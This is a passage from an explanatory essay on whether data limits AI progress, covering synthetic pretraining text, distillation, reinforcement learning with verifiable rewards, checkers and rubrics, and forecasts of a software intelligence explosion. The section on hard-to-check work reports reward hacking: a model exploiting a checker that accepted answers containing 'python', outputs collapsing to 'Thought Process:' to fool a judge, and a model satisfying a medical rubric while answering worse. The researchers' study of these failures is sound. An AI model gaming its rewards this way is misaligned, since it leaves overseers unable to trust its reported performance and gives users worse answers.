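*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) divides the 8 trillion into roughly 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. Generating text on this scale takes relatively little compute. Tramel calculates that generating the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 15% as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset.

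The measured gains are large but uneven. DatologyAI found that a model trained on a mixture containing 40% DatologyAI synthetic text needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of a lightly filtered web dataset. The advantage shrank from 7.7-fold to 2.7-fold when the comparison dataset also contained good synthetic text. DatologyAI sells this kind of data and supplied Arcee's.

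In Hugging Face's *Task-Seeded Synthetic Q&A Generation for Nemotron Pretraining*, further training that included synthetic questions and answers raised the score of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano by 11.1 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but by only 1.8 on the broader MMLU-Pro. Maths scores barely changed. These uneven gains suggest that the model learned something specific to GPQA's style or subjects.

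Tramel also describes an experiment that added worked reasoning to a fifth of the pretraining text for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's coding score rose from 41% to 50%, and the advantage grew in post-training. After reinforcement learning, it scored 32% on a harder coding test, compared with 13% for the model trained without that text. Synthetic text can therefore make later training more effective, as well as stretch a limited supply of web pages.

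### Is the gain a one-time tripling?

The useful test of Wang's estimate is how much more human text a laboratory would have needed to get an equally good model without synthetic text. The volume of synthetic text is the wrong measure, since Pleias multiplied its source text a thousandfold. Two teams estimated the extra human text needed by taking a small amount of web text and comparing the effect of rewriting it with that of repeating it.

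| Method | Human text | Gain over repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing each page up to 32 times (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 1.48× |
| Inserting explanations to make one long document per page (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 1.80× |
| Rephrasing with a fixed generator (Yu and Xiong) | 0.4 to 2.2 billion | 1.4× to 2.3× |
| Rewriting aimed at what the model has yet to learn (Yu and Xiong) | 0.4 to 4 billion | 3.4× to 8.6× |

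In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) produced about 18 times as much text as they started with, for a gain of less than half. The benefit of simple rephrasing levelled off at around 32 versions per page. Joining the versions into one long document, with the original at the end, worked better than shuffling them. Kim and colleagues suspect that a model learns more by reconstructing a detailed original from looser versions than by doing the reverse.

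Yu and Xiong did much better by updating the generator whenever the model stopped improving, and rewarding the generator for text the model had not yet absorbed. But they measured the gain by test scores, whereas Kim and colleagues measured how well the model predicted web text. Overall, Yu and Xiong's largest model beat one trained on the same amount of fresh text, but it did worse on a test of completing everyday passages. Their generator stopped improving the model after about three rounds.

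Both teams used generators that had already trained on far more text than the models trained on their output. Developers of frontier models may have no stronger model to use as a generator. Kim and colleagues' tests suggest that the benefit isn't only distillation, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at frontier scale.

Wang's estimate of a threefold gain from rewriting a fixed body of text is reasonable, though somewhat high for ordinary rephrasing and low for the best method. His view that the gain runs out also fits the evidence. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* describes another study in which the benefit of synthetic mathematics levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Tripling the usable text would postpone the data wall by about 1.3 years if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, or 2.7 years if they grow 1.5-fold.

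Rewriting can also turn text that filters would discard into useful training data. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, and the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. If this works for larger models, the usable share of the web is bigger than the 10 to 40% that Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

The estimate applies less well to checked solutions, because a laboratory can always set new problems and sample new answers. The limit there is the supply of problems and reliable checkers, which experts may have to provide. Rewriting existing text also can't fill gaps in what the text covers.

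### What distillation does to a data foundry

Distillation can be an efficient way to pass on a skill. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek described training smaller models to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own checked solutions. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model directly with reinforcement learning.

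This is a problem for anyone who pays for expert data. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million on 1,000 coding tasks at $5,000 each and sells access to the improved model. A rival with its own list of similar problems could buy 10,000 answers from that model and train its own model on them. At 20,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $3,000. The rival's model may not match the original, but it would gain some of the skill for less than a thousandth of the price.

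Von Werra concludes that no laboratory that sells access to its best model can stay ahead for long. He points out that developers of early reasoning models hid the reasoning to prevent copying, but people could still extract it with the right prompts. He expects the lasting advantage to come from models that a company keeps to itself. Laboratories already train large models that they never release and use them to teach smaller, cheaper ones. But they have to sell the smaller models to recover their costs, and rivals can then copy those.

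Distillation therefore makes a dataset worth less to its buyer but more to the industry. A laboratory that expects rivals to catch up within six months will pay only what a six-month lead is worth, even if the data would improve every model on the market. Laboratories could then buy too little expert data, although more would speed up progress. That would support Wang's claim about the bottleneck but weaken his business case, because a company that copies a skill doesn't have to buy the data behind it.

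Rivals can't copy all the benefit of training tasks at once, or buyers wouldn't pay a large premium for exclusive rights to them. Tasks are also harder to copy than written answers, because a customer sees what the model produces but not the grader used to train it.

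## Can reinforcement learning replace human labels?

A model can learn from its own answers, without human-written ones, if the grader is good enough. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But people may still have to supply the problems and the graders, and it is unclear how much the method can teach a model that it could not already partly do.

### One group of attempts

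Most open reasoning models use some version of a method from DeepSeek called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company used it to train a model called R1-Zero. The model writes 16 answers to a maths question. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (A second reward, for using the right format, is left out here.) The program then works out how far each reward r is from the group's average:

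A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to A. A cap limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a penalty discourages large drift from an earlier version of the model.

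| Right answers out of 16 | A for each right answer | A for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

The method therefore reinforces a rare success strongly. It doesn't identify which part of an answer made it right, so it reinforces a pointless detour as much as the key step. Over many groups of answers, this mostly averages out because pointless detours also appear in wrong answers.

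### Learning without demonstrations

DeepMind showed in 2017 that a program could learn to play Go without human examples. An earlier version of AlphaGo had learned from about 30 million positions in games between people. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and placed its first stones at random. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, learning from who won. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

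A language model can't start from nothing the way a Go program can. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so even random play gives the program something to learn from. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given three-token answer once in 10^15 attempts, on average. A model has to be right occasionally before RL can help, and it learns to do that from human text.

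DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, starting from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and skipping the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations. This raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers during 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly went back to check its own reasoning, although nobody had given it examples of this in post-training.

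The pretraining data for DeepSeek's model probably included examples of reasoning. Guo and colleagues say that it contained a lot of maths and code, and therefore a lot of written-out reasoning, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. People also supplied many of the questions used in RL. These included 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 bugs from real software projects. They came with answers or tests, or DeepSeek could construct tests for them. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them.

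R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. It mixed Chinese with English and scored only 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek prepared thousands of examples of readable reasoning with help from human annotators. Training on these examples initially lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. After further RL and training on general tasks, R1 reached 79.8% on AIME, so it was hardly better at maths than R1-Zero. But the examples and preference training made it a far better assistant, and it scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

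Guo and colleagues conclude that the key is "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" rather than large-scale human annotation. Their results support this for competition maths. But their list omits the pretrained model, and later experiments suggest that it accounted for much of the performance.

### One problem, and random rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. The answer key gave the wind speed as 12.8 miles an hour, slightly above the correct value, which rounds to 12.7. The untrained model already answered 12.7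 more than half the time.

A model can't learn much mathematics from a problem it could almost solve beforehand, even in a million attempts. Wang and colleagues found that part of the gain from training on either one problem or 1,209 came from putting answers in the right format. Encouraging more varied output, without marking any answers, raised the score by 27.4 points.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random during training. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed.

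The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to the cap on updates, which can strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and its answers on MATH-500 are more often correct when it does. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with such rewards raised the share of answers that used code from about 65% to more than 90%.

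*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that RL may have improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results partly by helping it recall answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a test released after the Qwen model, it completed none. Qwen had evidently seen many of the older problems in pretraining. Wu and colleagues then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards still brought steady improvement but random rewards did not.

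Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used newly generated problems, and some of its models still improved with random rewards. The paper applied RL to copies of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. RL barely helped the early copies, even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards. Once the model had entered mid-training, a late phase that uses a curated, task-focused mixture of text, even random rewards sometimes produced large gains.

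Mao and colleagues found that a small amount of the curated mixture made the model much more responsive to RL. They compared a copy from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, with one that had received 5 billion more tokens from the mixture, an increase of about a tenth of a percent. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. The first copy gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on which copy had written the answers, and the second gained 4.5 or 13.7. These are small models and easy problems, but the result helps explain why a single example can be enough. RL needs few labels when the model has already learned most of what it needs from earlier data.

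### New abilities or better odds?

If RL only brings out what a model has already learned, new abilities must come from elsewhere, and expert data is an obvious candidate. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether RL is limited in this way using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

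On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model (the model before RL) might solve the first 10% of the time and the second 2%. After RL, it might solve the first 90% of the time but never solve the second, because training strengthened habits that don't suit that problem.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model's pass@k | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
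| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

RL appears to make a model better when it gets one attempt at each problem, but worse when it gets 256. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. On one maths test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

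Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it solved in a set of school maths questions, and for 24 of those problems they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is harder because a program must pass a full set of tests. Distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. This favours Alexandr Wang's view, because the new ability came through data.

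The evidence on the other side is more scattered. Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards took Qwen beyond its base model's limit on their new arithmetic problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum that starts with easier problems can do the same for reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that both sides may be right, because RL mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve but may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence.

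Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem with any number of attempts. This standard is very strict because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a billion attempts. At 20,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, a billion attempts would cost $300 million. If RL raised the success rate to 10%, most people would say the model had learned to solve the problem.

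Better reliability on each step can also look like a new ability on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 1% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete the task about 82% of the time. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about short problems, RL could turn a model that almost never finishes a long task into one that usually does. But their result is evidence that RL won't supply knowledge the base model lacks.

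### The mathematics of 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had made with the company's model Claude (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). At the time, he still planned to explain the proof in talks and a written account. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. It gives a counterexample to the claim that every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. According to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

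Nobody had found either solution before, so neither was in any dataset. Memorisation, the main difficulty with MATH-500, therefore can't explain these results. The counterexample, which has passed proof checkers, also shows that a model's mathematics isn't limited to the best work people have produced. If a model needs data that displays a capability, the examples in that data evidently don't have to be as good as what the model produces.

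But the models had human work to build on. Mathematicians have written about both problems for generations, and a model can learn techniques from failed attempts and from successful proofs in related fields. Anthropic also uses example answers and human ratings in training. Outsiders don't know whether mathematicians wrote proofs or problems for these models, how much RL the models had on formal proofs, or how many attempts failed first. The results may therefore have depended mainly on verifiers, or on a great many mathematicians paid by Anthropic.

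Proof checking makes a low success rate tolerable. If a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a checker can reject the invalid ones. A mathematician needs only one valid proof, so the relevant measure is pass@k at a very large k. Surgeons and tax advisers can't make thousands of attempts and discard the failures.

Even with a proof checker, people still have to check what the formal statements mean. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that the checker for the proof language Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Experts can settle this for one famous problem by reading the statement carefully, but doing so for a training set of 100,000 problems is a large job.

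After the Riemann announcement, Alexandr Wang wrote that a lack of intelligence no longer held AI back. Lichtenberg reports that Wang's post listed the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". In 2024 Wang had included reasoning among the things for which data was missing. He now seems to have dropped that claim but still thinks AI needs more knowledge of particular fields, which experts can supply, though the experiments would still have to be run.

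### Can models build the environments?

Wang responds to the case for RL by arguing that experts still have to build the environments. Some of that work already takes less effort than it sounds, because people have produced so much checkable material. For example, Forethought describes environments in which a model has to reproduce existing software. Programmers built the original for its users, and a laboratory can now use it to set the task.

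DeepSeek automated test writing in a similar way. It had more than 7,000 programming-contest problems whose official tests were secret, so it used an earlier model to write programs that generate test cases. It then checked the tests against years of contest entries, throwing out any test that a known correct entry failed and keeping the remaining tests that caught known wrong ones.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) went further and had a model set its own tasks. Each task starts with a short program and an input. For example, the program might reverse a list and add up every other number, beginning with the first. Python runs it on the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and gets 12. The model can then practise three kinds of question: predicting the output, finding an input that gives 12, or working out the program from several inputs and outputs. Python can check the answers to all three,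 and the model can set a question without knowing the answer.

The model that solves the tasks is also trained to propose useful ones. If it solves a proposed task with probability p, the reward for proposing it is 1 − p, except that tasks it always or never solves get no reward. This favours tasks that the model can only just solve. It automates the calibration of difficulty that experts and laboratories otherwise do by trial and error. The process began with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

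The results can be compared with other RL runs that started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder.

| Training | Curated examples | Coding average | Maths average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| Curated coding tasks | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 |
| Curated maths problems | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| Tasks the model set itself | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 |

The tasks the model set itself improved it more than 22,000 curated coding tasks did on both measures. Although they were all about code, they improved its maths more than two thirds as much as 484,000 maths problems did. For a small model, this is strong evidence that people don't need to write every practice task.

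The maths figures deserve some caution because the average includes MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which Wu and colleagues found that other Qwen2.5 models had partly memorised. On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues' method raised the overall average by only 3.2 points, while training on human-made maths problems raised it by 4.5. The method worked better on larger models, but it depends on Python to produce the right answer, and no interpreter can do that for a merger agreement.

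When there is no such program, a model can mark its own answers by majority vote, answering a question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers differ from one another and rarely match a wrong majority. The method can work for a while on small sets of problems, but in longer training the model grows confident in its own mistakes. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the score the model was trained to raise kept rising.

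A little outside checking helps a lot. In one study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but the same number of labels on random problems did not. In another, a Lean proof check on the majority answer did about as well as a full answer key. Experts may therefore be able to label a well-chosen fraction of a training set and leave the rest to the model.

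Models are less reliable at writing tests without such help. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of model-written tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the known correct repair. In the same work, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. The counterargument is weakest in programming, where mistakes are common but can be found cheaply because software can run the task, the test and the repair.

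### Work that is hard to check

How good does a checker have to be? If its errors are random, there is a simple measure:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it passes) − (share of right answers it rejects)

A checker that passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7, and in theory the model learns at about 70% of full speed. The rewards carry no information when J is zero, and they favor wrong answers when it is negative. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, leaving a J of 0.2, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Qwen models can improve on this test even with random rewards, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

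Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In a controlled arithmetic test, researchers made the checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this fault, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. A checker can perform very well on a fixed set of answers and still fail in training, because the model keeps producing new ones.

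The checkers that suit mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but sometimes reject a right one, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. They are much less useful outside mathematics, and recognised only 35 to 58% of the right answers to general science questions.

Essays, diagnoses and business plans need a judge, which is usually another language model. These judges tend to be too generous, and some are easy to fool. In one training run, the judge accepted the words "Thought Process:" as an answer, and 94% of the model's outputs turned into those words. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they make the same mistakes. One study found that nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

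To train R1 on general requests, DeepSeek had a model compare pairs of answers and trained a reward model on 66,000 of these comparisons, so even the preferences did not come directly from people. But it used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. Where it had no reliable reward, it used examples made with human annotators.

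Kan and colleagues report that most verifiers are now rubrics. A rubric can fail if the judge misapplies a criterion or if the criteria leave out something important.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical rubrics that separates errors by the judge from flaws in the rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not met grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge prevented this. Yet when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The model had learned to satisfy the rubric but had become worse at answering the question. A better judge can't fix this, so someone who knows what a good medical answer looks like has to rewrite the rubric.

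Rewriting a rubric still takes far fewer expert hours than writing the answers would. Verification is harder in science. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that a computer can check a derivation, but testing a claim about the physical world often requires an experiment. Von Werra's essay also suggests that RL may only have to unlock an ability once, after which distillation can spread it to other models. If so, the whole industry might need even an expensive verifier only once per ability.

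## What does the argument imply for how soon general AI arrives?

If a laboratory has to collect data on each kind of work before a model can do it, general AI will arrive field by field, as fast as the data can be collected. But if models become able to learn a job as quickly as people do, most of that data collection will be unnecessary. Two essays from 2026, one by Will DePue and one by the research organisation Forethought, make opposing forecasts based on these possibilities.

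### Collect the data first, or find a better learner first

DePue thinks laboratories already have nearly all the methods they need. With more compute and a little algorithmic progress, he expects pretraining and RL to be enough for most economically valuable work. He compares this to chess, which people once thought required general intelligence but which programs mastered without it. He expects software, mathematics and most other work to go the same way, with physical work about three years behind. He thinks laboratories still lack data covering the economy, and writes that the speed of automation will be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data" about it.

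Under this argument, the arrival date depends on how much cognitive work existing data doesn't cover and how much more laboratories can cover each year. Suppose existing data covers a fifth of all cognitive work and laboratories add another tenth each year. A model could then do half of the work after three years and four fifths after six. Collecting data twice as fast would halve the wait, but doubling the number of chips wouldn't shorten it. DePue gives no figure for existing coverage or the yearly increase, so we can't calculate a date from his essay.

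Forethought puts the steps in a different order. AI first takes over AI research. The automated researchers then find a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. Finally, AI uses that method to learn other jobs from a few months of recordings. A lack of data on accounting or law doesn't delay the first two steps, because AI research doesn't require those skills.

DePue and Forethought both accept that today's models need far more data than people do, but they disagree about how soon research will change that. DePue accepts that a much more efficient learner may emerge, but he considers fundamental progress slow and unpredictable, and thinks it best to plan without it. Forethought expects automated research to compress many years of such progress into one. DePue's caution fits the record of research done by people, but it is a weaker guide to research done by AI. Anthropic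 already had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026).

### Three phases and three kinds of shortage

Forethought divides the future into three phases. In the first, ordinary scaling continues until AI matches people at AI research. The second is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the number of chips stays roughly constant. In the third, AI learns the rest of the economy's jobs. A different kind of data could run short in each phase.

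| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces them too | Few records of good research judgement |
| Rapid software progress | Little effect | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | No human writing about techniques that AI invents |
| Broad deployment | Little effect if AI learns as efficiently as people | Little effect, since people also learn from messy examples | Specific jobs, mostly inside companies |

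In the first phase, the main worry is coverage. Forethought thinks that if RL continues to generalise poorly, laboratories may have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the research process. AI research would then be another field on DePue's list, though recording it would be unusually convenient because the laboratories already employ the people they would need to record.

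Some evidence suggests that models are acquiring research judgement anyway. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a large part of research, but a researcher can choose each step well and still be working on the wrong project.

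Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research needs less judgement than mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas AI researchers mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. A model that persistently tries combinations of known ideas could get far without being able to ask deep questions. The argument is plausible, but testing an idea takes more computation in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a failed proof with almost no computation, while a failed training method may use thousands of hours on expensive chips before anyone can tell that it failed.

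In the second phase, Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter little. Better software reduces the data that a model needs, and researchers can test many ideas on the same dataset. Compute could still be a limit, since some inventions help only when models train with more of it. The Transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, grew with compute. Forethought warned in a September essay that this could prevent the explosion. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) now judges the effect small. He argues that companies probably measure their progress every few months, and that compute grows too little in that time to inflate the result much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the matter.

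### Running out of human examples

Continued improvement in the second phase requires data that passes the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best human work. An undergraduate's solution to a problem is below that ceiling, while a leading researcher's step-by-step account of designing an experiment is near it, as is a task in which a model must rebuild a complex program written by experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models, which is an attempt to collect data near the ceiling.

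Passing the ceiling requires creating better data than any that exists. A model can think about a problem for a long time, produce a better answer than usual, and train on that answer so that it can do as well more quickly. An expert can also write a task that no person could solve but whose solution is easy to check. A model's successful attempts at that task are then above the ceiling. The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can exceed the best human work where a reliable checker exists.

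Outside such fields, the ceiling could matter a great deal for forecasts. Many predictions of rapid software progress extend the past trend in algorithmic efficiency, and much of that trend may have come from selecting better human data. If so, the forecasts assume that AI can keep improving at the same rate after it has outgrown that data. Forethought acknowledges this weakness in its own forecasts, but points out that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

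The "paradigm tax" comes from a shortage of written material about new ideas. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system doing research invented a replacement, its successor would have only one technical report about the new design to learn from. Models learn poorly from a few examples, so the successor might be worse at research on the new design than AI had been at research on the Transformer. AI could then fall behind human researchers again just after overtaking them.

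A laboratory can help its models learn a new technique by having models write a large and varied body of material about it, or by improving how they learn from small amounts of text. Both take time and compute. A laboratory could avoid this extra work by ignoring promising but unfamiliar techniques, but that would slow progress too. People also have to learn new techniques from scratch, and Forethought expects AI eventually to do this better than they can, because thousands of copies can practise at the same time.

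A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter version raises a more serious difficulty. Good research judgement goes out of date as a field moves, so researchers must keep updating it from a small number of recent results. If AI can't do that, it may need human-level sample efficiency before an intelligence explosion can begin, whereas Forethought expects the explosion to produce that efficiency. People could supply the judgement for a while, as Forethought expects them to at first, but progress would then depend on how fast they could work.

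### Can progress slow down and still accelerate?

Forethought claims that the ceiling and the tax will slow each step of progress, but that each step will still be faster than the last. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If data problems make every step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months. The total rises from five months to seven and a half, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

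The arithmetic works because the handicap is the same both times. In general, if two successive steps would take t₁ and t₂ without data problems, and these problems multiply the times by h₁ and h₂, progress accelerates only if

h₂ × t₂ < h₁ × t₁

The next table also tries a handicap that grows from 1.5 to 2, and a case in which progress would have accelerated only slightly.

| Time for each step without data problems | Handicap of 1.5 both times | Handicap of 1.5, then 2 |
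|---|---|---|
| 4 months, then 1 | 6 months, then 1.5 | 6 months, then 2 |
| 4 months, then 3.5 | 6 months, then 5.25 | 6 months, then 7 |

A growing handicap makes little difference when acceleration is strong. In the first row, the second handicap would have to reach 6 before progress stopped accelerating. When acceleration is weak, a modest increase in the handicap is enough to make progress slow down.

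The handicap may grow, at least for a time. Human textbooks will still contain most of what a model needs to know after AI's first important invention, but much less of it after the tenth. People can also check work just above the human-quality ceiling more easily than work far above it. On the other hand, the handicap should shrink as AI gets better at learning from little text. Forethought also considers the possibility that improving data gets steadily harder just below the ceiling and no harder beyond it. In that case, passing the ceiling would remove an obstacle that had slowed progress for years.

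The claim is therefore sound if the underlying acceleration is strong, but it doesn't show that it will be. Forethought says it would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. That is a judgement, and no experiment has yet measured the size of either effect.

### A thousand people for four months

Forethought's estimate for broad deployment is that 1,000 people in each occupation could record enough of their work in four months, once AI learns as efficiently as a person. They would produce

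1,000 × 4 ÷ 12 = 333 years of experience

That is more than 100 times the experience a person gets in three years of learning an occupation. The cost would also be manageable. If the economy had 1,000 occupations and each volunteer received $5,000 on top of an ordinary salary, the recordings would cost $5 billion, less than data vendors' current annual revenue.

The estimate depends on how efficiently the model learns, which is the point on which DePue and Forethought disagree.

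| Data needed, compared with Forethought's estimate | Experience needed per occupation | People recorded for four months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 333 years | 1,000 |
| 10 times as much | 3,333 years | 10,000 |
| 100 times as much | 33,333 years | 100,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | 333,333 years | 1 million |

A laboratory could recruit 10,000 accountants, but it couldn't recruit a million people in most occupations because most have fewer workers than that. If AI models still learned as inefficiently as they do today, laboratories would achieve broad deployment much as DePue describes, by writing tasks and buying records for one field after another.

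Recording more people also doesn't help with events that a short recording misses. Four months of accounting may leave out the annual accounts, and no recording of that length can show whether a new product succeeded after three years. Old files can fill part of the gap. For work whose results take years to appear, even an AI that learned very efficiently would have to learn from historical records or wait for the results.

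### Who would hand over the data?

Forethought is more uncertain about whether companies would allow the recordings. Its estimate assumes that the whole world cooperates, but businesses worry about helping their competitors, and AI vendors win customers by promising never to train on their data. One reader of DePue's essay says that many publishers who sold OpenAI their archives in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they have since realised how much the data was worth.

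Laboratories might overcome this by paying enough. If AI could create far more value from a company's data than the company could, a laboratory could pay more than all the company's expected profits and still come out ahead. DePue suggests that laboratories use their highly valued shares to buy whole companies, run businesses at a loss for the data, and persuade important companies to stop deleting old records even before any purchase is agreed.

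Bargaining can fail even when every company would gain if they all sold their data. Forethought imagines three companies in the sandwich industry that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company now controls the last scarce ingredient and takes $4 of the $5. That is more than the $3 it would get from an equal split of the $9, so it holds out. The other two are left with $1 between them, down from $2, so they have no reason to sell first. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is, but laboratories would face something like it whenever a job spans several companies.

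An exclusive deal, with a separate model for each company, avoids this problem but shrinks the dataset. In four months, a company with 50 accountants would record about 17 years of experience, a twentieth of what 1,000 accountants would record. Models trained under such deals would therefore have to learn even more efficiently than Forethought's main estimate requires. Such deals also produce many specialised models, so companies might automate a great deal of work before any one system could do most of it.

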